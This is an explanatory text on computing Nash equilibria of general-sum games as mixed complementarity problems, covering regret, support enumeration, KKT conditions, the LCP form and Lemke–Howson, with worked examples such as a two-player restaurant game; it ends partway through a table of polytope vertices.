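# Computing Nash equilibria in general-sum games as mixed complementarity problems

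## Games, mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

Game theory studies situations in which several people or firms each make a choice, and each one's result depends on what all of them chose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, possibly randomised, from which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Equilibria of very small games can be found by hand, but larger games call for a computer. One common method is to write the equilibrium as a mixed complementarity problem, a list of inequalities in which, for every available choice, at least one of two quantities must be zero: the probability of making that choice, or the amount a player loses by making it instead of their best choice. General-purpose solvers such as PATH handle problems of this form. Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, do not need this method because linear programming solves them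 quickly. General-sum games, in which the players' payoffs need not add up to a constant, are harder.

Economists want software to compute equilibria because their models have become too complex to solve by hand, and von Stengel (2002), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, argued that such software allows more detailed models. Computer scientists took up the problem seriously once the internet had become a marketplace. Engineers encounter it in electricity markets. In February 2025, New England's grid operator added a new reserve product to its wholesale market, hoping that gas-fired power plants would buy fuel in advance instead of relying on the spot price. Ent, Zakeri and colleagues (2025), in *A Risk-Based Equilibrium Analysis of Energy Imbalance Reserve in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets*, modelled generators, buyers and arbitrageurs as each maximising its own profit. They combined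 each participant's optimality conditions with the condition that supply meets demand, and solved the resulting system with PATH. In the model, the product made little difference when participants were risk-neutral, but generators bought more fuel in advance when participants were risk-averse.

The participants in that model take prices as given, which makes it easier to solve than most games. *Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?* (2025) notes that in the simplest electricity markets of this kind, the equilibrium is the solution of a single optimisation problem. This no longer holds when bidders know they can move the price. *Strategic Pricing in Electricity Markets with Pollution Constraints* (2026) describes a market with such bidders on which PATH performed too poorly to use. The study used another solver instead, but each candidate still had to be checked for profitable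 deviations, because some solutions of the rewritten problem were not equilibria.

### Payoffs, best responses and regret

In a normal-form game, each player has a finite list of choices, called pure strategies, and a table of their payoffs for every combination of the players' choices. With two players, the tables are a matrix A for the row player and a matrix B of the same shape for the column player, and the pair (A, B) is called a bimatrix game.

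Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, uses a game small enough to solve completely. Alice and Bob are choosing a restaurant. Alice prefers Italian food and Bob prefers Thai, but both would rather eat together than apart. Alice picks the row and Bob the column, and each cell holds Alice's payoff and then Bob's:

| | Bob: Italian | Bob: Thai |
|---|---|---|
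| Alice: Italian | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: Thai | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In matrix form, A = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and B = [[1, 0], [0, 2]].

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, written as a vector of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The row player's mixed strategy is x and the column player's is y. The players randomise independently, so row i and column j are played together with probability xᵢyⱼ, and the expected payoffs are xᵀAy for the row player and xᵀBy for the column player. If Alice and Bob each choose by tossing a fair coin, each cell has probability 1/4 and each player's expected payoff is (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75.

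The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies played with positive probability. A best response to y is a strategy that maximizes the row player's expected payoff against y, and a best response to x is defined in the same way for the column player. Against a fixed y, row i earns (Ay)ᵢ, and the mixed strategy x earns the average of these payoffs with weights xᵢ. This average equals the largest of the payoffs exactly when every row with positive weight earns that largest payoff. So a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy in its support is a best response.

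A player's regret is the most they could gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. For the row player, it is the largest entry of Ay minus xᵀAy. When both toss coins, Alice earns 0.75 but would earn 1 by always going Italian, so her regret is 0.25. Bob's is also 0.25, since he would do better by always going Thai. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile (one mixed strategy for each player) in which every player's regret is zero.

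### The three equilibria of the restaurant game

Two equilibria are easy to see. Both going Italian is one, because switching alone would lower Alice's payoff from 2 to 0 and Bob's from 1 to 0. Both going Thai is the other, because switching alone would lower Alice's payoff from 1 to 0 and Bob's from 2 to 0.

Suppose instead that Alice mixes. Both her rows must then be best responses with the same expected payoff, so 2y₁ = y₂. Since y₁ + y₂ = 1, this gives y = (1/3, 2/3). Bob is therefore mixing too, and his columns must also have the same expected payoff, which means x₁ = 2x₂ and x = (2/3, 1/3). Each player's expected payoff is 2/3. There is no fourth equilibrium, because if either player chooses one option with certainty, the other's only best response is to make the same choice.

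In the mixed equilibrium, Alice's probabilities depend on Bob's payoffs and his depend on hers, which matters for computation. If Alice liked Italian food more, so that her payoff of 2 became 3, her own probabilities would not change, but Bob's would shift to (1/4, 3/4). The two eat apart with probability 5/9, and each would be better off in either pure equilibrium, even the one at the restaurant they like less. In a zero-sum game, any average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, but this game lacks that property. Averaging its two pure equilibria gives a strategy pair in which each player tosses a fair coin, and both players have regret.

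Computers work to finite precision, so in practice people often accept a small regret instead of none. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player's regret exceeds ε. Doubling every payoff doubles every regret, so ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs, which by convention are first scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the restaurant game, this means halving the payoffs, and the strategy profile in which each player tosses a coin is then a 1/8-Nash equilibrium.

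*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) uses the same name for a stricter condition, which requires every pure strategy in a player's support to have a payoff within ε of a best response. Suppose Bob always goes Italian and Alice does so 99 per cent of the time. In scaled payoffs Alice's regret is only 0.01, but Thai falls short of her best response by 1. The two conditions are still closely related, because *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) gives a fast procedure that converts any profile with regrets of at most ε²/8 into one that meets the stricter condition with ε.

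### Nash's theorem

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game, with any number of players, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. His proof builds a map that nudges each player towards better strategies. For each pure strategy i, let gᵢ be the amount by which it would beat the player's current expected payoff, or zero if it would not. The map replaces the probability xᵢ by

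xᵢ′ = (xᵢ + gᵢ) / (1 + g₁ + g₂ + …).

At an equilibrium every g is zero, so the map leaves the profile unchanged. Conversely, suppose that the map leaves a profile unchanged. Each player has a strategy in their support that earns no more than their average payoff, so its g is zero. The map divides that strategy's probability by the denominator, which must therefore equal 1, so all the g's are zero and no player has regret. The equilibria are thus exactly the fixed points of the map. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself always has a fixed point. The mixed-strategy profiles form such a set and the map is continuous, so an equilibrium exists.

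The existence proof does not show how to find the fixed point. Applying Nash's map repeatedly can work in the restaurant game. If both players start by choosing each option with probability 1/2, one step gives x = (0.6, 0.4) and y = (0.4, 0.6), and further steps approach the mixed equilibrium. The same method can fail in matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if two coins show the same face and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. From a starting point slightly away from it, each application of the map multiplies the distance by about √2, so the iterates spiral outward. Chen and colleagues write that existence proofs of this type "do not usually lead to efficient algorithms".

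With three players, the expected payoff of a pure strategy involves products of the other players' probabilities, so the equations are no longer linear. Nash's example is a simplified three-player poker game with one-card hands that are either high or low. In its only equilibrium, the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308. The payoffs are rational, but this probability is irrational, so a computer cannot output it exactly as a fraction. Nash suspected that much more complex games would require approximate computation.

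### Guessing the supports

With two players the position is much better, provided that someone supplies the supports. Let S be a guess at the row player's support and T a guess at the column player's. The unknowns are x, y and the two equilibrium payoffs u and v, and the conditions are:

- x is a probability distribution that is zero outside S, and y is one that is zero outside T;
- (Ay)ᵢ = u for every row i in S, and (Ay)ᵢ ≤ u for every other row;
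- (xᵀB)ⱼ = v for every column j in T, and (xᵀB)ⱼ ≤ v for every other column.

Every line is a linear equation or inequality. The conditions on y and u do not involve x and v, so the problem splits into two linear programs. Any solution is an equilibrium, and if no solution exists, the guess was wrong. Linearity also explains why two-player games avoid the problem with square roots. If the payoffs are rational, so are the coefficients of the linear system, and such a system has a rational solution whenever it has any solution.

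A guessed pair of supports can fail because a strategy outside the support has a higher payoff, or because the equal-payoff conditions require a negative probability. Both happen for one support pair in a 3×2 game from von Stengel's chapter, with matrices A = [[0, 6], [2, 5], [3, 3]] and B = [[1, 0], [0, 2], [4, 3]]. Suppose the row player uses rows 1 and 3 and the column player uses both columns. Rows 1 and 3 have equal payoffs only if y = (1/2, 1/2), which yields 3 from each, but row 2 then yields 3.5, so the row player would switch to it. The columns have equal payoffs only if x₁ + 4x₃ = 3x₃, so one of the probabilities would have to be negative. Using rows 1 and 2 instead gives an equilibrium with x = (2/3, 1/3, 0) and y = (1/3, 2/3), and using rows 2 and 3 gives one with x = (0, 1/3, 2/3) and y = (2/3, 1/3). The only other equilibrium is pure, with row 3 and column 1.

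Trying every pair of supports in this way is called support enumeration. It always finds an equilibrium, but the number of pairs grows exponentially. A player with n strategies has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, so an n×n game has (2ⁿ − 1)² pairs. Most of these can be skipped if the game is nondegenerate, meaning that no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than it has strategies in its support. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (2021) explains that the two supports of an equilibrium in such a game always have the same size. The column player's support contains only best responses to x, so it cannot be larger than the support of x, and the same argument applies with the players swapped. The number of remaining pairs still grows exponentially with n.

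| Strategies per player | All support pairs | Pairs of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,046,529 | 184,755 |
| 20 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 50 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 1.0 × 10²⁹ |

At a billion pairs a second, the equal-sized supports of a 50×50 game would take some three trillion years.

A search over supports often ends early, since many games have an equilibrium with small supports, but in some games it takes much longer. *Unit Vector Games* (2015) considers games with m rows and 3m columns in which every equilibrium uses all the rows and exactly m columns, and only 3^(m/2) of the possible column sets give an equilibrium. For m = 10, that is 243 sets out of 30,045,015, so a search in random order tests about 123,000 sets on average before finding one.

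Finding *all* equilibria is a separate and harder task, if only because there can be so many. In the n×n coordination game, where both players earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, every non-empty set of strategies is the common support of an equilibrium, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2026) rates as best for this task a method that lists the corners of a polytope (a many-dimensional polygon) defined by the payoffs and matches them with corners of a second polytope. If one player has a fixed number d of strategies and the other has n, then as n grows, support enumeration takes on the order of n^d steps and the corner method about n^(d/2). For d = 6, these are n⁶ and n³.

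Computer scientists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's size. For a bimatrix game, the size is the number of strategies together with the number of digits needed to write down the payoffs. If the work grows as the cube of the number of strategies, doubling that number multiplies the work by eight, whereas under support enumeration, adding just one strategy for each player roughly quadruples it. The distinction is crude, because a polynomial-time algorithm with a huge exponent would be useless in practice, but exponential growth eventually exceeds any polynomial. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so zero-sum games can be too, and each guess of supports can be tested quickly. For general-sum games, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that produces even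 one equilibrium. The main reason to doubt that one exists is that Chen and colleagues proved the two-player problem complete for a class called PPAD.

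## Writing the equilibrium conditions as a complementarity problem

Support enumeration first guesses which strategies the players use, then solves linear conditions for the probabilities. A complementarity problem combines both steps in one system. Deciding, for each strategy, whether its probability or its loss relative to the best response is zero amounts to choosing the supports. Ferris and Munson, in the manual for the PATH solver, describe the general task as choosing, from 2n inequalities, n that will hold as equations.

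### From best responses to one system

Fix the column player's strategy y. The row player's expected payoffs Ay are then a fixed list of numbers, and a best response is a solution of a linear program:

maximise xᵀ(Ay) subject to x₁ + … + xₘ = 1 and x ≥ 0.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions identify the optimum of such a problem by attaching a number, called a multiplier, to each constraint. Let u be the multiplier for the equation and rᵢ ≥ 0 the multiplier for xᵢ ≥ 0. Ganzfried (2026), in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, turns the maximisation into a minimisation by changing the sign of the payoff, and then combines the objective and the constraints in one function, the Lagrangian. For a bimatrix game this is

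L = −xᵀAy + u(x₁ + … + xₘ − 1) − (r₁x₁ + … + rₘxₘ).

At an optimum, the derivative of L with respect to each xᵢ is zero, and a multiplier rᵢ can be positive only if xᵢ = 0. So the KKT conditions are:

- −(Ay)ᵢ + u − rᵢ = 0 for every row i;
- xᵢ ≥ 0, rᵢ ≥ 0 and xᵢrᵢ = 0 for every row i;
- x₁ + … + xₘ = 1.

The first line gives rᵢ = u − (Ay)ᵢ. Substituting this for rᵢ leaves the condition 0 ≤ xᵢ ⊥ u − (Ay)ᵢ ≥ 0 for each row i, where ⊥ means that at least one of the two inequalities holds as an equation. The quantity u − (Ay)ᵢ is the slack of row i. The multiplier u is free, meaning it may have either sign, because its constraint is an equation.

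The column player's linear program has the payoffs Bᵀx and a multiplier v, and its KKT conditions have the same form. Stacking the two sets of conditions, with **1** for a vector of ones, gives the full system:

- 0 ≤ x ⊥ u**1** − Ay ≥ 0;
- 0 ≤ y ⊥ v**1** − Bᵀx ≥ 0;
- **1**ᵀx = 1, with u free;
- **1**ᵀy = 1, with v free.

A game with m rows and n columns has m + n + 2 unknowns and the same number of conditions. The vector y is a constant in the row player's linear program and x is a constant in the column player's, but both are unknown in the stacked system. Von Stengel reaches the same system through linear programming duality. The dual of the row player's program is to find the smallest u that is at least as large as every entry of Ay, and the complementarity condition links a program's solution to its dual's.

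### Why the solutions are exactly the equilibria

Suppose (x, y) is an equilibrium. Let u be the largest entry of Ay and v the largest entry of Bᵀx. All slacks are then non-negative. If xᵢ > 0, row i is a best response, so (Ay)ᵢ = u and its slack is zero. The same holds for the columns, so (x, y, u, v) solves the system.

Now suppose (x, y, u, v) solves the system. The slack of each row times its probability is zero. Adding these products over all rows gives u − xᵀAy = 0, because the probabilities add up to 1, so u is the row player's expected payoff. No row earns more than u, so no mixture of rows does either, and the row player has no regret. The same argument shows that v is the column player's expected payoff and that the column player has no regret, so (x, y) is an equilibrium.

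The proof also shows that an equilibrium determines u and v uniquely, a fact that *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018) credits to Mangasarian. In the restaurant game, where A = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and B = [[1, 0], [0, 2]], the three equilibria give these values:

| Equilibrium | x | y | u | v | Alice's slacks | Bob's slacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Italian | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
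| Both Thai | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Mixed | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 2/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the first row of the table, Alice's slack of 2 for Thai food is what she would lose by going there alone. The pair of coin tosses fails the test. Against a coin-tossing Bob, Alice's rows earn 1 and 0.5, so u must be at least 1 to keep both slacks non-negative. With u = 1, Thai has slack 0.5 and probability 0.5, so their product is 0.25 instead of zero. This product equals Alice's regret because, when u is the best-response payoff, the products over a player's strategies always sum to u − xᵀAy, the definition of regret.

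Stacking KKT conditions also works for players with more complicated decisions. Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *MixedComplementarityProblems.jl*, stacks the conditions of two cars changing lanes, each with its own dynamics and acceleration limits, plus a shared constraint that keeps them apart. In a normal-form game, the KKT conditions guarantee that each player's strategy is optimal given the others' strategies, because each player solves a linear program. For players with yes-or-no decisions, however, *Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players* (2025) shows that every feasible point can satisfy the KKT conditions.

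### Linear, nonlinear and mixed problems

Complementarity problems come in three main types. In a linear complementarity problem (LCP), the data are a square matrix M and a vector q, and the task is to find z with 0 ≤ z ⊥ Mz + q ≥ 0. A nonlinear complementarity problem replaces Mz + q with any function F(z) that has as many components as z. A mixed complementarity problem (MCP) also gives each variable its own lower bound ℓᵢ and upper bound hᵢ, either of which may be infinite. For each i, exactly one of the following must then hold:

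- Fᵢ(z) = 0 and ℓᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ hᵢ;
- Fᵢ(z) > 0 and zᵢ = ℓᵢ;
- Fᵢ(z) < 0 and zᵢ = hᵢ.

*Mixed Complementarity Programming with GAMS* (Rutherford, 2002) lists the special cases of the MCP. If all the bounds are infinite, only the first line is possible and the MCP is a system of equations F(z) = 0. If every variable has a lower bound of 0 and no upper bound, the MCP is a nonlinear complementarity problem, or an LCP if F is linear.

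The two-player game is an MCP with z = (x, y, u, v) and

F(z) = (u**1** − Ay, v**1** − Bᵀx, 1 − **1**ᵀx, 1 − **1**ᵀy).

The probabilities have lower bound 0 and no upper bound, and u and v have no bounds. Since F is linear, the problem differs from an LCP only in having these two free variables, and von Stengel calls it a mixed LCP.

In this format, the bounds on a variable determine whether its condition is an equation or an inequality. Ferris and Munson say that both new and experienced modellers misunderstand this rule. This rule matters for games in three ways.

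The best-response condition (Ay)ᵢ ≤ u has to enter F as u − (Ay)ᵢ, because a variable with a lower bound of 0 needs a function that is non-negative. GAMS, a modelling language that economists often use to pass problems to PATH, rejects a "less than or equal" row paired with such a variable. If a modeller passes Ay − u**1** to a solver directly, the solutions are profiles in which the row player uses only the worst rows.

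Putting an upper bound of 1 on each probability can add solutions, even though no probability exceeds 1 anyway, because the function may be negative at an upper bound. When both players choose Italian, x₁ = 1 is at that bound, so u may fall below 2, and every value of u from 0 to 2 solves the problem. The strategies are still an equilibrium, but u no longer has to equal the payoff, and the solution is no longer an isolated point.

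If a variable's lower and upper bounds are equal, the problem places no condition on its function, and GAMS drops the row. Modellers use this to switch off parts of a model. In a game, fixing a strategy's probability at zero removes both the strategy and the check that it is unprofitable. If a modeller fixes Alice's probability of Italian and Bob's probability of Thai at zero, the problem has a solution in which Alice eats Thai food and Bob eats Italian, with u = v = 0, although each would gain by switching.

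### The shorter problem and its spurious solution

The free variables can be removed if both equilibrium payoffs are positive. Divide the row player's conditions by u and the column player's by v, and define x′ = x/v and y′ = y/u, so that each player's probabilities are divided by the *other* player's payoff. The result is an LCP:

- 0 ≤ x′ ⊥ **1** − Ay′ ≥ 0;
- 0 ≤ y′ ⊥ **1** − Bᵀx′ ≥ 0.

In standard form, z = (x′, y′), q is a vector of ones, and M has −A and −Bᵀ as its off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. Dividing x′ and y′ by their sums gives the equilibrium strategies, and the payoffs are v = 1/(x′₁ + … + x′ₘ) and u = 1/(y′₁ + … + y′ₙ).

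The complementarity problem also has a solution at z = 0 that is not a Nash equilibrium. Every variable there is 0 and every slack is 1, so all the conditions hold, but the variables sum to zero and cannot be normalized into probabilities. Game theorists call this solution the artificial equilibrium, and it corresponds to infinite payoffs, since y/u approaches zero as u grows. A solver that starts at z = 0 stops there immediately and reports no error. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, by contrast, is designed to start there and move away in its first step.

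The restaurant game shows how the extra solution fits in with the others. Because its matrices are diagonal, the LCP splits into one problem for Italian food, with variables x′₁ and y′₁, and one for Thai food, with variables x′₂ and y′₂. The Italian pair must be (0, 0) or (1, 1/2), and the Thai pair must be (0, 0) or (1/2, 1). Combining them gives four solutions:

| x′ | y′ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
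| (1, 0) | (1/2, 0) | Both Italian |
| (0, 1/2) | (0, 1) | Both Thai |
| (1, 1/2) | (1/2, 1) | Mixed equilibrium |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No equilibrium |

The n×n coordination game splits in the same way into n parts with two solutions each. This gives 2ⁿ solutions, and all of them except zero correspond to equilibria, so the game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria.

The zero solution is not geometrically special. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* cites a 1999 result by von Stengel that one can transform the two polytopes of a nondegenerate game to move any chosen solution to zero and still have polytopes in the standard form for a game. A solver therefore needs an explicit test to rule out the zero solution, such as checking that the sum of x′ is positive. The MCP needs no such test because its equations force the probabilities to sum to 1.

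Payoffs that are not positive cause a different problem. In matching pennies both equilibrium payoffs are 0, so the division is impossible. With the original payoffs of 1 and −1, the LCP has only the zero solution. If x′₁ > 0, its slack must be zero, so y′₁ = y′₂ + 1. Then y′₁ > 0, and its own slack condition gives x′₂ = x′₁ + 1. Then x′₂ > 0, which requires y′₂ = y′₁ + 1, a contradiction. Assuming x′₂ > 0 leads to a similar contradiction, and if x′ = 0, then y′ = 0 too. Adding 2 to every payoff fixes this without changing anyone's regret. The shifted game has u = v = 2, and its LCP has the solution x′ = y′ = (1/4, 1/4), which rescales to the equilibrium strategies (1/2, 1/2). Von Stengel's condition for the rescaling is weaker than strict positivity. It requires only that A and Bᵀ have no negative entries and no column of zeros. The restaurant game already meets this condition.

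### Where zero-sum games part from the rest

The MCP has the same form for every bimatrix game, so the difference between zero-sum and general-sum games must lie in the numbers. A problem is monotone if (F(a) − F(b))·(a − b) ≥ 0 for all a and b. For the two-player game, let d be the difference between a and b in the row player's probabilities and e the difference in the column player's. The terms with u and v cancel, which is the reason for writing the equations as 1 − **1**ᵀx instead of **1**ᵀx − 1, and what is left is

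(F(a) − F(b))·(a − b) = −dᵀ(A + B)e.

Only the symmetric part (M + Mᵀ)/2 of the system's matrix affects this quantity, and its only non-zero blocks are −(A + B)/2 and its transpose. If B = −A, these blocks are zero and so the quantity is always zero, which makes the problem monotone. *Evolution of mixed strategies in monotone games* (2022) reaches the same conclusion from a general test for monotone games. If A + B is not zero, some d and e make the quantity non-zero, and replacing d with −d reverses its sign, so the matrix is indefinite. In the restaurant game, A + B is 3 times the identity matrix, so d = e = (1, 0) gives −3 and d = (1, 0) with e = (−1, 0) gives +3.

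The link with linear programming comes from adding up all the products of probabilities and slacks. When the probabilities sum to 1, the total is

u + v − xᵀ(A + B)y.

Each product is non-negative, so they are all zero exactly when the total is zero. In a zero-sum game the last term disappears and the total is u + v. The equilibria are therefore the solutions of the linear program that minimises u + v subject to Ay ≤ u**1**, −Aᵀx ≤ v**1** and the conditions that make x and y probability distributions. This program splits into one in y and u and another in x and v, and von Stengel shows that the two are duals of each other. Rutherford advises against using an MCP when a model can be written directly as a linear program, because linear programming software is usually more efficient and reliable.

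Conversely, one can turn a linear program into a zero-sum game. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022) examines Dantzig's construction, which turns a program with m constraints and n variables into a symmetric game with m + n + 1 strategies per player. Dividing the other probabilities by that of the last strategy gives the solution of the linear program, so the method fails if the last strategy has probability zero.

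In a general-sum game, the term xᵀ(A + B)y remains, and it multiplies the unknowns x and y together. Von Stengel describes how Mangasarian used the negative of the total, xᵀ(A + B)y − u − v, to recognise equilibria. Its maximum over the points that satisfy the linear conditions is zero, and the equilibria are the points that reach this maximum. The function is neither convex nor concave, so a local maximum may not be global.

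Games whose payoffs add up to the same constant c in every cell fall on the same side of the boundary as zero-sum games, because subtracting c from all of one player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum and leaves every regret unchanged. *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* measures distance from the zero-sum case by the rank of A + B, the number of linearly independent rows in that matrix. Zero-sum games have rank 0 and the restaurant game has rank 2.

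Without monotonicity, an algorithm can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. *New Classes of Non-monotone Variational Inequality Problems Solvable via Proximal Gradient* (2025) writes a game with three rows and two columns as a variational inequality, a related format that keeps the sets of mixed strategies as constraints and so needs no u or v. One of its algorithms reached the solution from the starting point x = (0, 1/2, 1/2), y = (1/2, 1/2). From equal probabilities for all strategies, the same algorithm settled at x = (0.3548, 0.2742, 0.3710), y = (1/2, 1/2), which is not an equilibrium. Another algorithm in the paper generally converged to a solution.

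### Why there is no joint objective to minimise

Maximising the players' total payoff gives different conditions from the stacked system. The derivative of xᵀ(A + B)y with respect to x is (A + B)y, so the row player's condition would include the effect on the column player's payoff, whereas in the stacked system it contains only Ay. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other 0. The total is largest, at 6, when both cooperate, but then each has a regret of 2. The stacked system has a single solution, in which both defect, with u = v = 1 and a slack of 1 for cooperating.

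A different joint function does work for potential games, in which one function measures what each player gains or loses by changing strategy. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) shows that the players' separate derivatives are all derivatives of one function exactly when the game's Jacobian, the matrix of their derivatives, is symmetric. In a bimatrix game, the Jacobian's off-diagonal blocks are −A and −Bᵀ, so it is symmetric when A = B.

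The restaurant game can be brought into this form. Adding 1 to both of Alice's payoffs in the column where Bob goes Thai, and 1 to both of Bob's payoffs in the row where Alice goes Italian, gives both players the payoff matrix P = [[2, 1], [0, 2]] without changing what either gains by switching. The stacked system is then the set of KKT conditions for maximising xᵀPy jointly over both strategies. The two pure equilibria are maxima, with value 2. The mixed equilibrium also satisfies the conditions, but it is a saddle point with value 4/3, so a routine that climbs towards higher values would normally miss it.

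Matching pennies has no joint function that rises whenever a player gains by switching. In each of its four cells, one player gains by switching, and these switches lead around all four cells and back to the start. The function would have to rise at every step and still return to its original value, which is impossible.

In a zero-sum game (B = −A), the matrix of the MCP is antisymmetric, so the problem is monotone but no joint objective exists. In a common-payoff game (A = B), the players share an objective, but the problem is not monotone unless all the payoffs are zero. One equilibrium is still easy to find, because the cell with the largest payoff is always an equilibrium, so an indefinite matrix does not by itself make a game hard. A typical general-sum game is not monotone and has no joint objective.

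The same issue comes up in economic models. In *Robust Solution of Mixed Complementarity Problems*, the thesis that introduced the PATH algorithm, Dirkse writes that many complementarity problems are hard to state as the minimisation of a smooth function because their Jacobians are asymmetric. Rutherford's example is a market in which several suppliers ship goods to several cities. With a fixed tax per unit, the equilibrium still maximises a single function. With a tax set as a percentage of the price, it no longer does, but only one coefficient in the complementarity conditions changes.

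### Three or more players

With a third player whose mixed strategy is w, the first player's expected payoff from pure strategy i is the sum, over all j and k, of yⱼwₖ times the payoff in cell (i, j, k). When y and w are fixed, this sum is a constant, so each player still solves a linear program and the proof above still applies. But in the stacked system y and w are unknowns, so the products yⱼwₖ make the problem nonlinear.

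Take three neighbours, each of whom can volunteer to clear a shared path at a cost of 1/2. If at least one volunteers, everyone gains 1. A volunteer earns 1/2 whatever the others do. Someone who stays home earns 1 − yw, where y and w are now the probabilities that the two others stay home. If x is the first neighbour's own probability of staying home, the conditions are:

- 0 ≤ 1 − x ⊥ u − 1/2 ≥ 0;
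- 0 ≤ x ⊥ u − (1 − yw) ≥ 0.

If all three mix with the same probability, both slacks are zero and yw = 1/2, so each stays home with probability 1/√2, about 0.707. As in Nash's poker game, the solution is irrational even though the payoffs are rational.

The system for any number of players appears in Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025), in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, who call it a polynomial complementarity problem. Let pᵢ(a) be the probability that player i chooses action a, Uᵢ(a) the expected payoff of that action against the others' mixed strategies, and vᵢ the value for player i. The conditions for every player i and action a are:

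- vᵢ − Uᵢ(a) ≥ 0;
- pᵢ(a)·(vᵢ − Uᵢ(a)) = 0;
- player i's probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1;
- vᵢ lies between player i's smallest and largest payoffs.

An older formulation adds a slack variable and a yes-or-no variable for every action, where the yes-or-no variable records whether the action may have positive probability. Černý and colleagues prove that the two formulations are equivalent. Setting the yes-or-no variable to 1 for each action with positive probability and to 0 for the others turns a solution of their system into a solution of the older one. With six players and six actions each, their system has 42 variables and the older one has 114. Both systems also contain long payoff expressions. Each Uᵢ(a) in such a game is a sum of 7,776 terms, and each term multiplies five probabilities.

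Solvers that accept only products of two variables can still handle higher-degree products. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) introduces new variables for products of pairs. A four-player game needs only one set for the products of players 1 and 2 and another for those of players 3 and 4, because any three players include one of these pairs. Ganzfried (2026) adds finite bounds on the variables. In a normal-form game, a slack is a loss relative to the best response, so it cannot exceed the gap between the player's largest and smallest payoffs.

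Rutherford's earlier MCP for N-player games paired each player's expected payoff with the equation defining it, which left no variable to pair with the constraint that the player's probabilities sum to 1. Rutherford therefore added a variable for each player, divided the probabilities by it, and showed that it equals 1 at any solution. The KKT version doesn't need this variable because it pairs the value vᵢ with the sum constraint, and the other conditions imply that vᵢ is the player's expected payoff.

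To solve their system, Černý and colleagues drop the conditions on the products, keep the rest, and minimise the largest product, which they call ϖ. Because every game has an equilibrium, the global minimum is zero, and the points that reach it are the equilibria. Unlike the sum of the payoffs, this objective measures only how far a candidate is from solving the system. Player i's regret is at most the sum of the products pᵢ(a)·(vᵢ − Uᵢ(a)) over that player's actions, so it cannot exceed ϖ times the number of actions. For the coin tosses in the restaurant game, with the original payoffs, ϖ is 0.25 and the bound is 0.5, twice the actual regret. With six actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, ϖ = 10⁻⁶ guarantees a 0.000006-Nash equilibrium, but ϖ = 0.1 guarantees only that regret is at most 0.6.

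## The Lemke–Howson algorithm and Lemke's method

In 1964 Lemke and Howson published an algorithm that finds an equilibrium of a two-player game without trying supports one by one. It starts at the artificial equilibrium of the shorter complementarity problem and moves from vertex to vertex until it reaches a real equilibrium. A year later Lemke extended the idea to general linear complementarity problems. Unlike the original algorithm, the extension can fail, which matters in practice because PATH uses Lemke-style pivoting.

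### Two polytopes with labels

Without its complementarity conditions, the shorter problem describes two separate sets:

- P contains every x′ ≥ 0 with Bᵀx′ ≤ **1**;
- Q contains every y′ ≥ 0 with Ay′ ≤ **1**.

If A and Bᵀ have no negative entries and no column of zeros, both sets are bounded, so they are polytopes. A facet is a flat side of a polytope, where one of the inequalities holds as an equation. Edges connect the corners, which are called vertices.

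Each pure strategy has a number as its label, from 1 to m for the rows and from m + 1 to m + n for the columns. A point x′ has the label of row i if x′ᵢ = 0, and the label of column j if (Bᵀx′)ⱼ = 1, which means that column j is a best response to x. A point y′ has the label of column j if y′ⱼ = 0, and the label of row i if (Ay′)ᵢ = 1, which means that row i is a best response to y. So the pair (x′, y′) has a strategy's label exactly when the strategy is unused or a best response. In an equilibrium this holds for every strategy, so the equilibria are the pairs, other than (0, 0), that have all m + n labels between them.

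In the restaurant game, let labels 1 and 2 stand for Alice's Italian and Thai, and labels 3 and 4 for Bob's. P is a rectangle with sides 1 and 1/2, and Q is a rectangle with sides 1/2 and 1:

| Vertex x′ of P | Its labels | Vertex y′ of Q | Its labels | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 2 | (0, 0) | 3, 4 | Artificial equilibrium |
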